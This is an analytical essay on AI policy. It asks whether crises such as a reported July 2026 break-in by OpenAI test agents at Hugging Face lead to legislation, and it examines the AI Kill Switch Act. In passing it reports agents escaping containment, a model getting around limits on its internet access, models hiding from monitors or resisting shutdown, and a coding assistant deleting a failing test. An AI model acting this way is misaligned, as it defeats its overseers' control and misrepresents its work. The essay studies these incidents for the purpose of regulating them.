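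Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve it in the United States. When the *Washington Post* told her story in July 1962, a Senate committee had just weakened Senator Estes Kefauver's bill on the drug industry. Both chambers then passed a stronger version unanimously. The law is best known for requiring companies to prove that their drugs work, although thalidomide did work as a sedative and was simply unsafe. Congress passed that requirement because Kefauver had already written it. The law left out his plan to make companies license their patents to competitors, which had less to do with public safety and would have cost the industry more.

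The PATRIOT Act followed the same pattern, but faster. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the Clinton administration asked for broader wiretapping powers, and Congress refused some of them. The Justice Department asked for similar powers within days of the September 2001 attacks, and Congress granted most of them six weeks later. Members had little time to read the text. Congress set several of the surveillance powers to expire after four years, but later made most of them permanent.

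Dodd-Frank took much longer, even though the financial crisis was the worst since the 1930s. Democrats held the presidency and large majorities in both chambers, but the bill still needed three Republicans to get 60 votes in the Senate. The law left regulators to write several hundred rules, including a limit on banks' own trading that they didn't finish until December 2013.

The four laws in the table were chosen because they passed, so we can't use them to estimate how often shocks lead to laws. Some mass shootings have led to federal gun laws, and others haven't. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, a bill to expand background checks got 54 votes in the Senate and failed. Almost ten years later, Congress passed a modest gun safety law a month after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment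 on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) lists that law, the 2021 infrastructure act and the 2022 semiconductor act as proof that crises bring the parties together. But only the gun law clearly followed a specific shock. Politicians had wanted to spend more on roads and bridges for years before Covid-19.

### Why did Covid-19 lead to so little prevention?

Governments responded to the COVID-19 pandemic on an enormous scale but did much less to prevent the next one. Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion in March 2020, and public money helped companies develop vaccines in under a year. President Biden proposed $30 billion for pandemic preparedness in 2021, but the large spending law that Congress eventually passed in August 2022 contained none of it. Congress did create a White House office for pandemic preparedness in a spending bill that December. Countries adopted an international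 pandemic agreement in May 2025, without the United States.

Birkland found something similar for hurricanes. Relief has millions of identifiable beneficiaries, but nobody can point to the people a prevention programme would save. Covid was also unlikely to open a policy window because the parties disagreed about almost everything connected with it, including where the virus came from.

That dispute held back rules on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous or more transmissible to study it. The Senate didn't hold a hearing on the subject until August 2022, more than two years into the pandemic, and only Republicans took part, according to AllSides' *Senate Witnesses* (2022). The Biden administration issued a new policy in May 2024. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* described it as an attempt to balance benefits against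 risks, and correctly predicted that Trump would replace it with something harsher. In May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began, Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. A later president can revoke that order.

### Would an AI "warning shot" change anything?

Some AI researchers have long hoped for a warning shot, an AI accident bad enough to frighten governments but small enough to recover from. *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) used Covid to argue against relying on one. At the time, Nate Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects advanced AI to cause human extinction unless governments or developers change course.

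In early 2021 Soares advised people worried about AI to treat pandemic policy as a practice run. He told them that if they couldn't get gain-of-function research banned after a pandemic that killed millions and cost trillions, they wouldn't get governments to coordinate on AI. He thought the biological case was far easier because the research had few defenders and little commercial value, and governments paid for much of it. Companies stood to make enormous profits from AI, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe was more abstract. By October 2022 he judged that the effort on pandemic policy had achieved "approximately nothing".

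Soares argued only about whether governments would respond helpfully, and he left open that a warning shot might have other effects. He also considered two replies. One was that AI might need only small and imprecise government interventions, which he didn't find plausible. The other was that advisers worried about catastrophe were still junior and would have more influence by 2041. He had some sympathy for this, but wanted to know why anyone should expect them to be so much more effective then than in 2021.

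Soares posted the essay on the forum LessWrong as So8res, and several well-known AI researchers replied. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that governments can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one, and that Covid was only one example. Even so, he suggested only about a 10% chance of a sensible response to AI. Others proposed more examples, such as the limits on nuclear weapons and the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals. Kaj Sotala recalled a finding by the philosopher Anders Sandberg that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. This supports Soares's argument, because many people want AI.

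Better evidence against him came on 7 October 2022, the day after he posted, when the Commerce Department announced sweeping limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. The limits were costly and disruptive, and no AI disaster had prompted them. The United States was evidently willing to treat AI as a national security matter in a way it never had with gain-of-function research. But a government that takes AI seriously won't necessarily make it safer. If it fears losing a race, it may respond to an alarming demonstration by spending more on AI.

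Other critics of Soares agreed that a reaction might be helpful, harmful or close to random. They saw this uncertainty as a reason to prepare, because work done in advance could affect which reaction occurred. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* argues for planning specifically for ambiguous events and notes that hardly anyone is doing so. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* goes further, arguing that preparation accounts for most of a warning shot's effect. Its author changed course on seeing ChatGPT after spending years working out what various AI abilities would imply, while people without those prior beliefs saw a clever chatbot. The essay attributes the failure of several earlier warning shots to disagreement among experts at the time.

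Experts can usually explain away an AI accident or crisis, for instance as a bug that engineers have fixed. Yudkowsky made this argument about signs of AGI. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists features that make an event harder to dismiss: it should come early enough to allow a response, make a strong impression, happen suddenly and surprise people.

Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, two AI safety researchers, had a different objection. They hoped a warning shot would change how AI companies behaved or lead to more safety research, and had never expected it to work mainly through governments. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, estimated the chance of each step needed for a warning shot to prevent disaster. He gave a 75% chance that one would happen, 50% that people worried about AI would have a good plan, 35% that they'd have the influence to carry it out, and 5% that the plan would then make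 the difference between disaster and a good outcome. He called these quick guesses. Multiplied together, they come to about 0.7%. He was most pessimistic about the last step, which depends on how hard AI is to make safe, and was less doubtful than Soares about getting a plan adopted.

### What happened after AI agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Agents running on two of the models, one of them unreleased, escaped the closed test environment and got into outside systems, including Hugging Face's (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off for the test. Nobody was hurt, but METR, which investigated afterwards, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

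Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, the same day Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to test frontier models before release. On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. A week later Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during tests.

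Those events have most of the features on the warning-shot list. They were sudden, came before any catastrophe, and surprised even specialists. But they caused no injury that an ordinary voter could picture. People also disagreed about the lesson. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter saying that society might need a way to gain time. Nvidia and its allies concluded that defenders needed more freely available AI, because Hugging Face had used an open Chinese model to contain the attack.

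The companies acted before Congress did, much as Hubinger and Shah had hoped. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped its external cyberattack tests and paused some riskier training. But these interruptions were short and voluntary. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training, and OpenAI announced a wider pause.

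Josh Hawley began a Senate investigation in early September. Around the same time, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. On 15 September Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to set up a federal testing programme. In their letter, quoted by Solender, they wrote that "swarms" of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger.

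They didn't get a vote. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could "self-police", and he planned no action on AI before the House left for a six-week recess. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that no bill had enough support to reach the floor, and that Republican senators barely discussed the subject at their policy lunch that day. The next day, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance of action before the midterms was essentially gone. By the end of the month, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a weak one about electricity costs.

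The executive branch did somewhat more. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trump signed the voluntary accord with AI companies on 29 September, and that the White House group he set up to oversee AI has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. That is faster than Illinois, which won't require audits until 2028, but the president can drop the deadline at any time.

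### How much of this did the break-in cause?

The break-in probably caused less of the response than the timing suggests, because much of it was already under way. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their bill in September 2025, ten months before the break-in. Warner introduced his the day OpenAI took responsibility, so his staff must have written most of it earlier. A Senate bill from John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, still unpublished in September, builds on one that a committee approved in the previous Congress. The FRONTIER Act, the most comprehensive bipartisan bill in the House, grew out of a June draft.

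The White House had also begun to act before anyone publicly linked OpenAI to the attack. Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI and national security on 2 June, officials were negotiating voluntary standards with developers in early July, and by 17 July the administration was considering an independent body to vet models. An official confirmed on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating AI companies, and Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI's admission.

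The Kill Switch Act is the best candidate for a direct effect. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) calls it a direct response to recent incidents, but also reports that Lieu cited Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as a reason for it. The text also fits the break-in poorly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill's reporting duty excludes incidents during structured testing, which is where this attack began. The sponsors may have made a drafting mistake in a hurry, or they may have written much of the text before they knew what had happened.

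The break-in still mattered, even though the bills had been drafted earlier. On Kingdon's account, a crisis can lead to legislation only if bills are ready, and the sponsors used the attack to argue for theirs. It also gave Hawley something specific to investigate and companies a reason to pause training. It probably brought some bills forward by weeks or months and made a bipartisan coalition easier to assemble, without winning enough votes to pass anything.

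The election may have changed the bills more. In September the FRONTIER Act would still have stopped states from making many of their own rules on AI development. On 19 November, 16 days after Democrats won both chambers, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published a revised outline that lets stricter state laws stand. Hashim and colleagues count three serious frontier safety proposals at the start of December, none of which would override stronger state laws, and they call this a remarkable shift. But Lieu's bill, which he wanted passed before the new Congress, was still in committee in late November. The Associated Press expects supporters of AI safety rules to have difficulty even with Democrats in charge.

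### Why did the Nvidia scandal move Congress faster?

On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials believed that Alice Huang, a former executive at the Singapore data centre company Megaspeed, was a Chinese intelligence asset. They said she had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed was a large Nvidia customer, and investigators suspected it of helping restricted chips reach China. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair, resigned on 12 November and got his job back 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after he resigned.

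Huang testified to House members for nearly 12 hours on 1 December. He said that he hadn't believed she was a spy and that Nvidia obeyed export law. But according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang accepted that some American AI chips had ended up in China, which he had previously denied (WXXI News, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026).

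Two days later, shortly before Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee, its chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to let three chip bills into the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, citing unnamed sources, that his was the last approval the bills needed to be included. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of the most advanced chips to China. The Chip Security Act would require chips sent abroad to be trackable, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The defence bill itself still had to pass, though it has done so every year for about half a century.

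| | Hugging Face break-in | Nvidia scandal |
|---|---|---|
| When it became public | 16 July; OpenAI named 21 July | 29 October |
| Main bills by 4 December | No law; Kill Switch Act in committee | Three bills cleared for the defence bill |
| Time since the story broke | 20 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Earlier progress | Drafts and a previous Congress's bill | A House committee vote of 42–2 in January |
| President's position | Against binding rules | For keeping the best chips from China |

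The gap in speed comes partly from how much work Congress had already done. Kasanmascheff dates the 42–2 vote on the AI Overwatch Act to January, nine months before the scandal (*US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Eastland writes that the three bills had been in development for months and changed little at the end. The sponsors needed to persuade reluctant leaders, and the scandal gave those leaders a reason to agree.

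The best evidence that the scandal mattered is that a similar measure failed a year earlier. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House persuaded Congress to remove that measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the annual defence bill. Its sponsor, the Republican Jim Banks, tried again in 2026 with a related proposal in the same annual bill, and this time the leaders agreed. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that Nvidia, the most effective opponent of chip controls, had become the clearest example of why they were needed. The scandal also made it hard for Nvidia to send Huang to reassure senators about China.

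Other things had also changed since 2025. According to the same article, Republican leaders had a reason to settle the terms before Democrats took over in January. Nvidia had also told investors to expect no revenue from China, which gave it less reason to fight for sales there, though it still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in the region in the quarter to October. It's hard to say how much of the difference from 2025 was due to the scandal, but without it the White House might well have blocked the bills again.

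The president's position is probably the most important difference between chip controls and safety rules. Trump has often said that China shouldn't have Nvidia's best chips, and he wants the money in the defence bill. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues that Trump would have to accept almost anything in the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, gave a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the measures would pass. Marketplace published his estimate on the day Scott agreed, so it may already be too low.

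Chip controls also have an advantage because both parties see AI as a national security issue. At the hearing, Scott told senators that "we are of one mind" on national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The same politicians disagree about limits on American developers, because opponents can say that such limits would help China. The chip bills could slow Chinese companies' training of frontier models, but they put no safety duties on OpenAI or Anthropic, so another attack like the one in July could happen even if the controls worked perfectly.

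Congress would be better prepared for a second AI accident in 2027. Several bills now exist, a House caucus on AI safety plans to respond to incidents, and the Democrats who will run both chambers mostly favour oversight. Someone who was sceptical of warning shots in 2022 could point out that the president still hasn't consented, even after the first accident. An accident that killed people might win that consent, but it might also lead to a rushed law assembled from existing proposals, as in October 2001.

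## Would the laws that pass reduce the risk?

A law passed in response to an AI accident may do nothing to prevent the next one. It may regulate the wrong thing, as local limits on data centres do if the danger is a model escaping its developer's control. Companies may weaken it while legislators are writing it, or win over the officials who apply it. Or the agency in charge may lack the legal power, staff or information to enforce it. Each problem needs its own remedy. For example, hiring more inspectors won't fix a law that regulates the wrong thing.

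Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it can keep out competitors. The new American frontier laws show little sign of this. Their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so small rivals escape most of the burden.

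Capture is more likely to come from a regulator's dependence on the industry's expertise. America's aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because Boeing had the engineers. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Frontier developers know their own models far better than any agency does, so AI regulators would also be tempted to delegate work to the companies they oversee.

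Regulatory capture is often hard to distinguish from ordinary compromise. When New York cut its maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million, it brought its law closer to California's, which is a reasonable aim. But $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter anyone.

Some proposals contain almost nothing to enforce. The Stop Rogue AI Act would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology to work out how organisations can find, track and control AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The institute writes standards but can't fine a company for ignoring them.

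### Could regulation make AI more dangerous?

Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer, argues in *AI Regulation Is Unsafe* (2024) that people worried about AI shouldn't assume governments will help. He separates misuse, in which people use AI as a dangerous tool, from misalignment, in which AI systems act against human interests. He expects governments to respond to misuse with some reasonable rules and many costly ones, because they tend to protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense.

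Tabarrok is more pessimistic about misalignment. Most of the people a global catastrophe would harm live outside any given country, and many aren't born yet, so they can't vote in its next election. He points to public debt and climate change as cases where governments have left large burdens to future generations. He also expects governments to exempt their own militaries and to race each other to build military AI. Regulation could then restrict useful civilian work while the most dangerous work continued with public money. Barnett, by contrast, based his forecast on the view that governments would adopt fairly sensible rules by default.

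The point about militaries has held up, since the EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Tabarrok's claim that no government would seriously consider regulating misalignment now looks wrong. Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, and members of Congress from both parties have sponsored bills on shutting down rogue systems. But governments can take an interest in a problem without having a good incentive to solve it, and he could reply that these laws require little.

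The main reply to the argument that governments have bad incentives is that unregulated development may be worse still. Companies also have short time horizons, and they compete with each other. A company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than $1 trillion, however much damage its model does, so its owners have too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

Tabarrok therefore has to show that a rule would leave people in more danger than having no rule, which is harder than showing that the rule would be flawed. Supporters of regulation have to show that the version likely to pass, after lobbying and with the staff an agency will really have, would reduce the risk. Critics often make an easier argument by comparing real governments with an ideal market, and supporters often do the same by comparing real companies with an ideal regulator.

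The case for passing a law that could turn out good or bad depends heavily on how much damage a bad one could do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% with no law, 8% with a good law and 10.5% with a bad one. If *p* is the probability that the law is good, passing it reduces the risk when 2*p* is greater than 0.5(1 − *p*), which means when *p* is above 20%. If a bad law would instead raise the chance of catastrophe to 12%, *p* has to be above 50%.

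A law that only requires disclosure would probably do little damage. It could give the public false reassurance, or a company might run fewer tests to avoid having anything to report. A federal law could do much more damage by overriding stricter state laws, and a government takeover of frontier development could do the most, because the same officials would then both develop AI and regulate it. Tabarrok's argument is therefore a strong objection to putting governments in charge of AI but a weak one to making companies report accidents.

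### What happens when a rule misfires?

People who worry about hasty legislation can point to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. It banned people from bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works, mainly to stop them from copying films and music. But printers, garage doors and tractors also contain copyrighted software. In 2003 the printer company Lexmark used the act to get a court order against a company whose chips let other firms' toner cartridges work in Lexmark printers. An appeals court threw out the order the following year.

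The act also discouraged people who look for security flaws. In 2001 the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and his colleagues withdrew a paper on weaknesses in a music-protection system after the recording industry threatened legal action. They presented it a few months later, after going to court. The act's exceptions for encryption research and security testing were narrow. Researchers didn't get a broad exemption until 2015, and it expires unless officials renew it every three years.

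The example is better evidence against regulating early than against regulating quickly. Congress worked on the bill for about 15 months and delayed the ban for another two years, but few members could have foreseen that tractor owners would need to get past a software lock to make repairs. An AI law might make a similar mistake by banning people from evading a model's safety restrictions. Legislators would have criminals in mind, but the ban could also stop outside researchers from checking whether the restrictions work.

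### What would the AI Kill Switch Act require?

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, H.R. 9917, 2026) avoids punishing researchers by leaving tests out of its definition of an incident, but this may have created a different problem.

The bill applies to AI systems whose developers used more than $100 million of computing power, priced at current American cloud rates. It covers a system only if the company also offers it to others, for instance through a website or a programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue can count towards that total. The bill exempts personal, academic and other non-commercial uses.

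The cost test will cover fewer models as computing gets cheaper. If a company rents Nvidia H100 chips for $2 an hour and gets 40% of their peak speed, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, slightly less than the 10^26 in the state laws. If the price halved, the same money would buy about 1.4 × 10^26, and some models would no longer count. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update this test every year, which should limit the problem if the department does so.

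Within 90 days of enactment, the department would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop the system from running;
- cut off all of its users, or only the accounts that pose a risk;
- shut it down completely.

A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. There are four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
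- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from whatever is monitoring it;
- loss of control, which means the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

If the department decides an incident has happened, it can order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company must preserve the model and its records while it complies. It can ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order.

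The penalties are much larger than those in the state laws. The maximum is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency section. After 25 days at the higher rate, a company would owe $500 million, which equals the revenue threshold for being covered by the law. Minor violations don't count if the company corrects them within 30 days.

The department can use these powers only after an incident has occurred. That would work for a faulty system doing gradual damage, but it might be too late for one that had already copied itself to computers its developer doesn't control, because the order goes to the developer. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reports, so officials wouldn't have to wait for the harm.

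Who would hold the power also matters. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the kill switch. An administration could refuse to act against a company it favoured, or threaten one it disliked. The court review and the required report to Congress limit threats more than inaction, because there is no order to appeal if officials don't act. Supporters quoted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office argue that no current law guarantees that developers can shut their systems down, and that reliable shutdown controls would help companies sell AI for higher-stakes work.

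### Would the bill have covered the attack on Hugging Face?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and the bill counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The attack "may not itself qualify" for a shutdown order, according to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident*. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* concludes that the law would not cover the attack at all.

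TechRepublic's more cautious reading is probably better. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI no longer controlled the environment once its agents reached another company's servers. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped. OpenAI could answer that the whole episode was still "other structured testing", a phrase the bill doesn't define. A court might take months to settle that argument, but the emergency powers are meant for situations where days matter.

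It is also unclear which systems the bill would cover. At least one of the models involved was unreleased, and, as Broadband Breakfast notes, the bill covers systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI sells other large models and would surely meet the revenue test for those, but the test counts revenue from "such technology". If that means all of a company's large models together, the exemption mostly disappears, but if it means each model separately, a new model would be exempt until the January after the year in which it earned $500 million.

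Under the stricter reading, a company could escape the law by keeping its most powerful model for internal use. Leicht fears that heavy-handed rules would push companies to do this, and this bill could have the same effect by accident. The stricter reading would also exclude a model that a developer uses only to speed up its own AI research.

The timing explains part of the mismatch. The posted draft is dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed the break-in (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026), so the sponsors can't have written this version in response to the news. They introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives ten days later and cited the break-in as an example of the danger. They didn't have long, but they could have added a sentence about tests that go wrong.

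Leaving out tests altogether makes sense, because testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and a company that had to report every time they succeeded would either flood the department with reports or test less. A better rule would exempt behaviour that stays inside the test and cover any system that gets out of it or affects people who didn't agree to take part. This would protect ordinary red-teaming and still cover the July attack.

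The definition of loss of control, by contrast, may be too broad. An AI coding assistant that deletes a failing test so that its program seems to work is pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. Read literally, the bill would require a report about this within 15 days. The department could receive thousands of reports of minor failures while a break-in at another company went unreported.

### Has the EU defined incidents any better?

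Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The EU law defines an incident by its results, while the Kill Switch Act mostly defines it by what the system does.

| | AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Resisting shutdown, hiding from monitors, loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills 10 people or costs $100 million | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment |
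| Must harm have happened? | Only for the deaths-or-damage trigger | Yes |
| Tests | Excluded | Mostly exempt before a model's release, except in real-world conditions |
| Deadline | 15 days | "Without undue delay" |
| Who can change the definition | Congress | The European Parliament and the Council |

The EU's approach works well for a medical system that injures patients but badly as a warning system, because a model's escape attempt might not be reportable if it failed and hurt nobody. A regulator would most want to hear about that case, since there would still be time to act. The American bill would cover it if it happened outside a test.

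The EU has partly made up for this through its voluntary code of practice. Developers who signed it agreed to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of the company's systems, within five days. But a company that hasn't signed can rely on the narrower definition in the law.

### Are the most effective rules the hardest to pass?

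Advocates of strict rules often suspect that legislators will reject the proposals that would work. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tries to test this with simulations, using a collection of 1,233 laws, bills and other official AI measures. A language model is given a description of a proposal, sometimes with earlier events or records of how the people and companies involved have behaved, and predicts whether the proposal will be adopted, whom it will affect and whether it will help or harm them. In some versions one model considers everyone together, and in others simulated participants exchange messages and revise their positions.

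The simulated negotiations didn't help much. A single model was better at predicting who would gain or lose than the separate participants were, even after they had talked. In one simulation of the 2022 chip controls, ten participants sent each other 270 arguments and none changed position.

The model scored 80% at predicting whether a proposal would be adopted when given only the proposal, and 89% when also given the events leading up to it. These scores average the accuracy on adopted and failed proposals, so guessing gets 50%. But a rule based only on where a proposal came from scored 86%, because American federal bills nearly always fail (14 of 558 AI-related bills became law over six Congresses), while many of the measures collected from other governments had been adopted. When the model predicted outcomes for American bills from their titles, its score fell to about 55%, barely better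 than guessing.

The model's training data may also have included some of the outcomes. Le and colleagues chose an older model, trained on text up to September 2021, to rule this out for decisions from 2024 onwards. In their own check, it still gave the right answer for four of six outcomes from 2023 or later. They have saved 68 predictions to score after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, which will be a much better test.

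The result about effective rules comes from an earlier version of the system. Le and colleagues describe that version in an appendix and no longer claim the result as a finding. Simulated politicians, voters and companies estimated the chance that a government would adopt each measure, a person scored how well the measure would work, and the system multiplied the two numbers.

| Measure | Chance of adoption | Effectiveness score | Product |
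|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI voices in robocalls | 82% | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| Disclosure of election deepfakes | 72% | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| Audits for discrimination | 55% | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Voluntary company commitments | 85% | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| Licence to train frontier models | 8% | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| Broad liability for AI harms | 18% | 0.2 | 0.04 |

Le and colleagues call the frontier licence "effective-but-unadoptable". Consistent with that, real legislatures have passed disclosure rules but no frontier licence. But two of the three measures with the top score for effectiveness are also among the easiest to adopt, and broad liability scores badly on both effectiveness and ease of adoption. The table therefore doesn't show a general conflict between effectiveness and political appeal.

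The effectiveness scores also aren't comparable across policies. A robocall ban gets 0.8 for stopping robocalls and a licence gets 0.8 for controlling frontier models, but that doesn't mean they would prevent equal harm. Someone who chose a policy by the last column would pick the robocall ban even if they cared only about catastrophe.

The earlier system predicted adoption reasonably well, getting 37 of 48 decisions from 2023 to 2025 right. It did better on clear cases (95%) than on hard ones (66%). The scoring was generous, because any forecast between 25% and 75% counted as correct for decisions that were still pending or only partly adopted.

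None of this tests whether a law would work. Nobody has observed a frontier licence in operation, so the 0.8 used for it in the calculation is an assumption. Evidence would require comparing accidents, company behaviour or safety practices before and after a law, or between places with and without one. For catastrophes that have never happened, even that comparison would mostly measure warning signs.

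The simulated effect of a crisis also looks too strong. After a simulated attack on the electricity grid, the system raised the chance of a frontier licence from 8% to 82%. The July break-in led to no such law, but it was far less damaging than a grid attack, so it doesn't refute the 82% figure. Le and colleagues say that the direction of the change matters more than the exact figures.

Their system also suggested making a licence more acceptable by phasing it in over three years and helping displaced workers. A long delay might win votes, but Europe and Colorado both changed AI laws before the duties took effect, during similarly long waits. The system seems to have included the added support but not the added chance of repeal.

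The appendix is more useful for checking a draft law for flaws. One of its worked examples is a law that requires developers to report serious incidents to an authority with no power to respond. A company could report that its model was dangerous and keep running it without breaking that law. Requiring faster or more detailed reports wouldn't fix this, but letting the authority pause the model would. A careful reader can find this flaw without relying on the simulation's forecasts.

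### What lets a weak first law improve?

The most useful feature of an AI law is a power to change its rules without passing another law, but that power has to cover the rules most likely to go wrong. The Kill Switch Act would require Homeland Security to update its definitions of covered companies and covered technology every year, but doesn't give it the same power over the definition of an incident. Officials could extend the law to smaller developers, but it's unclear whether they could extend it to tests that go wrong. EU law has a similar gap. The Commission can change the computing threshold for its strictest model rules but not the definition of a serious incident.

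American legislators have had to be more explicit about such powers since 2024, when the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. If the Kill Switch Act's sponsors want officials to decide what "structured testing" means, the safest course is to say so in the bill. The same power could let an administration friendly to the industry weaken the rules, but a legislature can limit that risk by setting a minimum in the law and allowing the agency only to add to it.

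Review dates make legislators reconsider a law. An expiry date puts more pressure on them because the law lapses unless they act, but a deadlocked Congress could let a good law lapse as easily as a bad one. Expiry dates also don't reliably remove questionable rules, as the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers showed. For AI, a required public review every two years is probably safer than automatic expiry, as long as the reviewers can see the incident reports. The copyright law's three-yearly review eventually produced exemptions for security researchers, though it took 17 years to give them a broad one.

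Neither feature helps much without expert staff. The Kill Switch Act would put the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge. The agency lost roughly a third of its workforce in 2025, and it would have to judge within days whether a company had shut down a system that only a few hundred people fully understand. The FRONTIER Act would let a new under secretary of commerce license outside organisations to assess developers. That would add expertise quickly, but if developers chose and paid their own assessors, the assessors would have a reason to be lenient.

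American drug law shows how much a weak law can be improved. The 1906 act mostly punished false labels. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe, but a drug could still go on sale after 60 days if the regulator didn't object. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market under that law by repeatedly finding the company's application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. As a pharmacologist and doctor, she could see what was missing from the company's evidence.

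## How likely is a binding US federal law in the next few years?

The chance that Congress passes a law putting safety duties on frontier developers by the end of 2028 is probably about one in three. It had passed none by 4 December 2026. The most detailed bill has sponsors from both parties, and the incoming Democratic majorities want regulation. But the president opposes binding rules, and the bill's Democratic sponsor is rewriting it in a way that will make Republican votes harder to get.

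### Has anything passed since the election?

Congress has passed one law related to AI since the midterms, and it does nothing about severe risk. Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December. It speeds up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). It also makes regulators require new data centres to have a plan either to pay for the extra electricity demand they create or to build their own power sources. By making data centres easier to build, the law may speed up AI development slightly.

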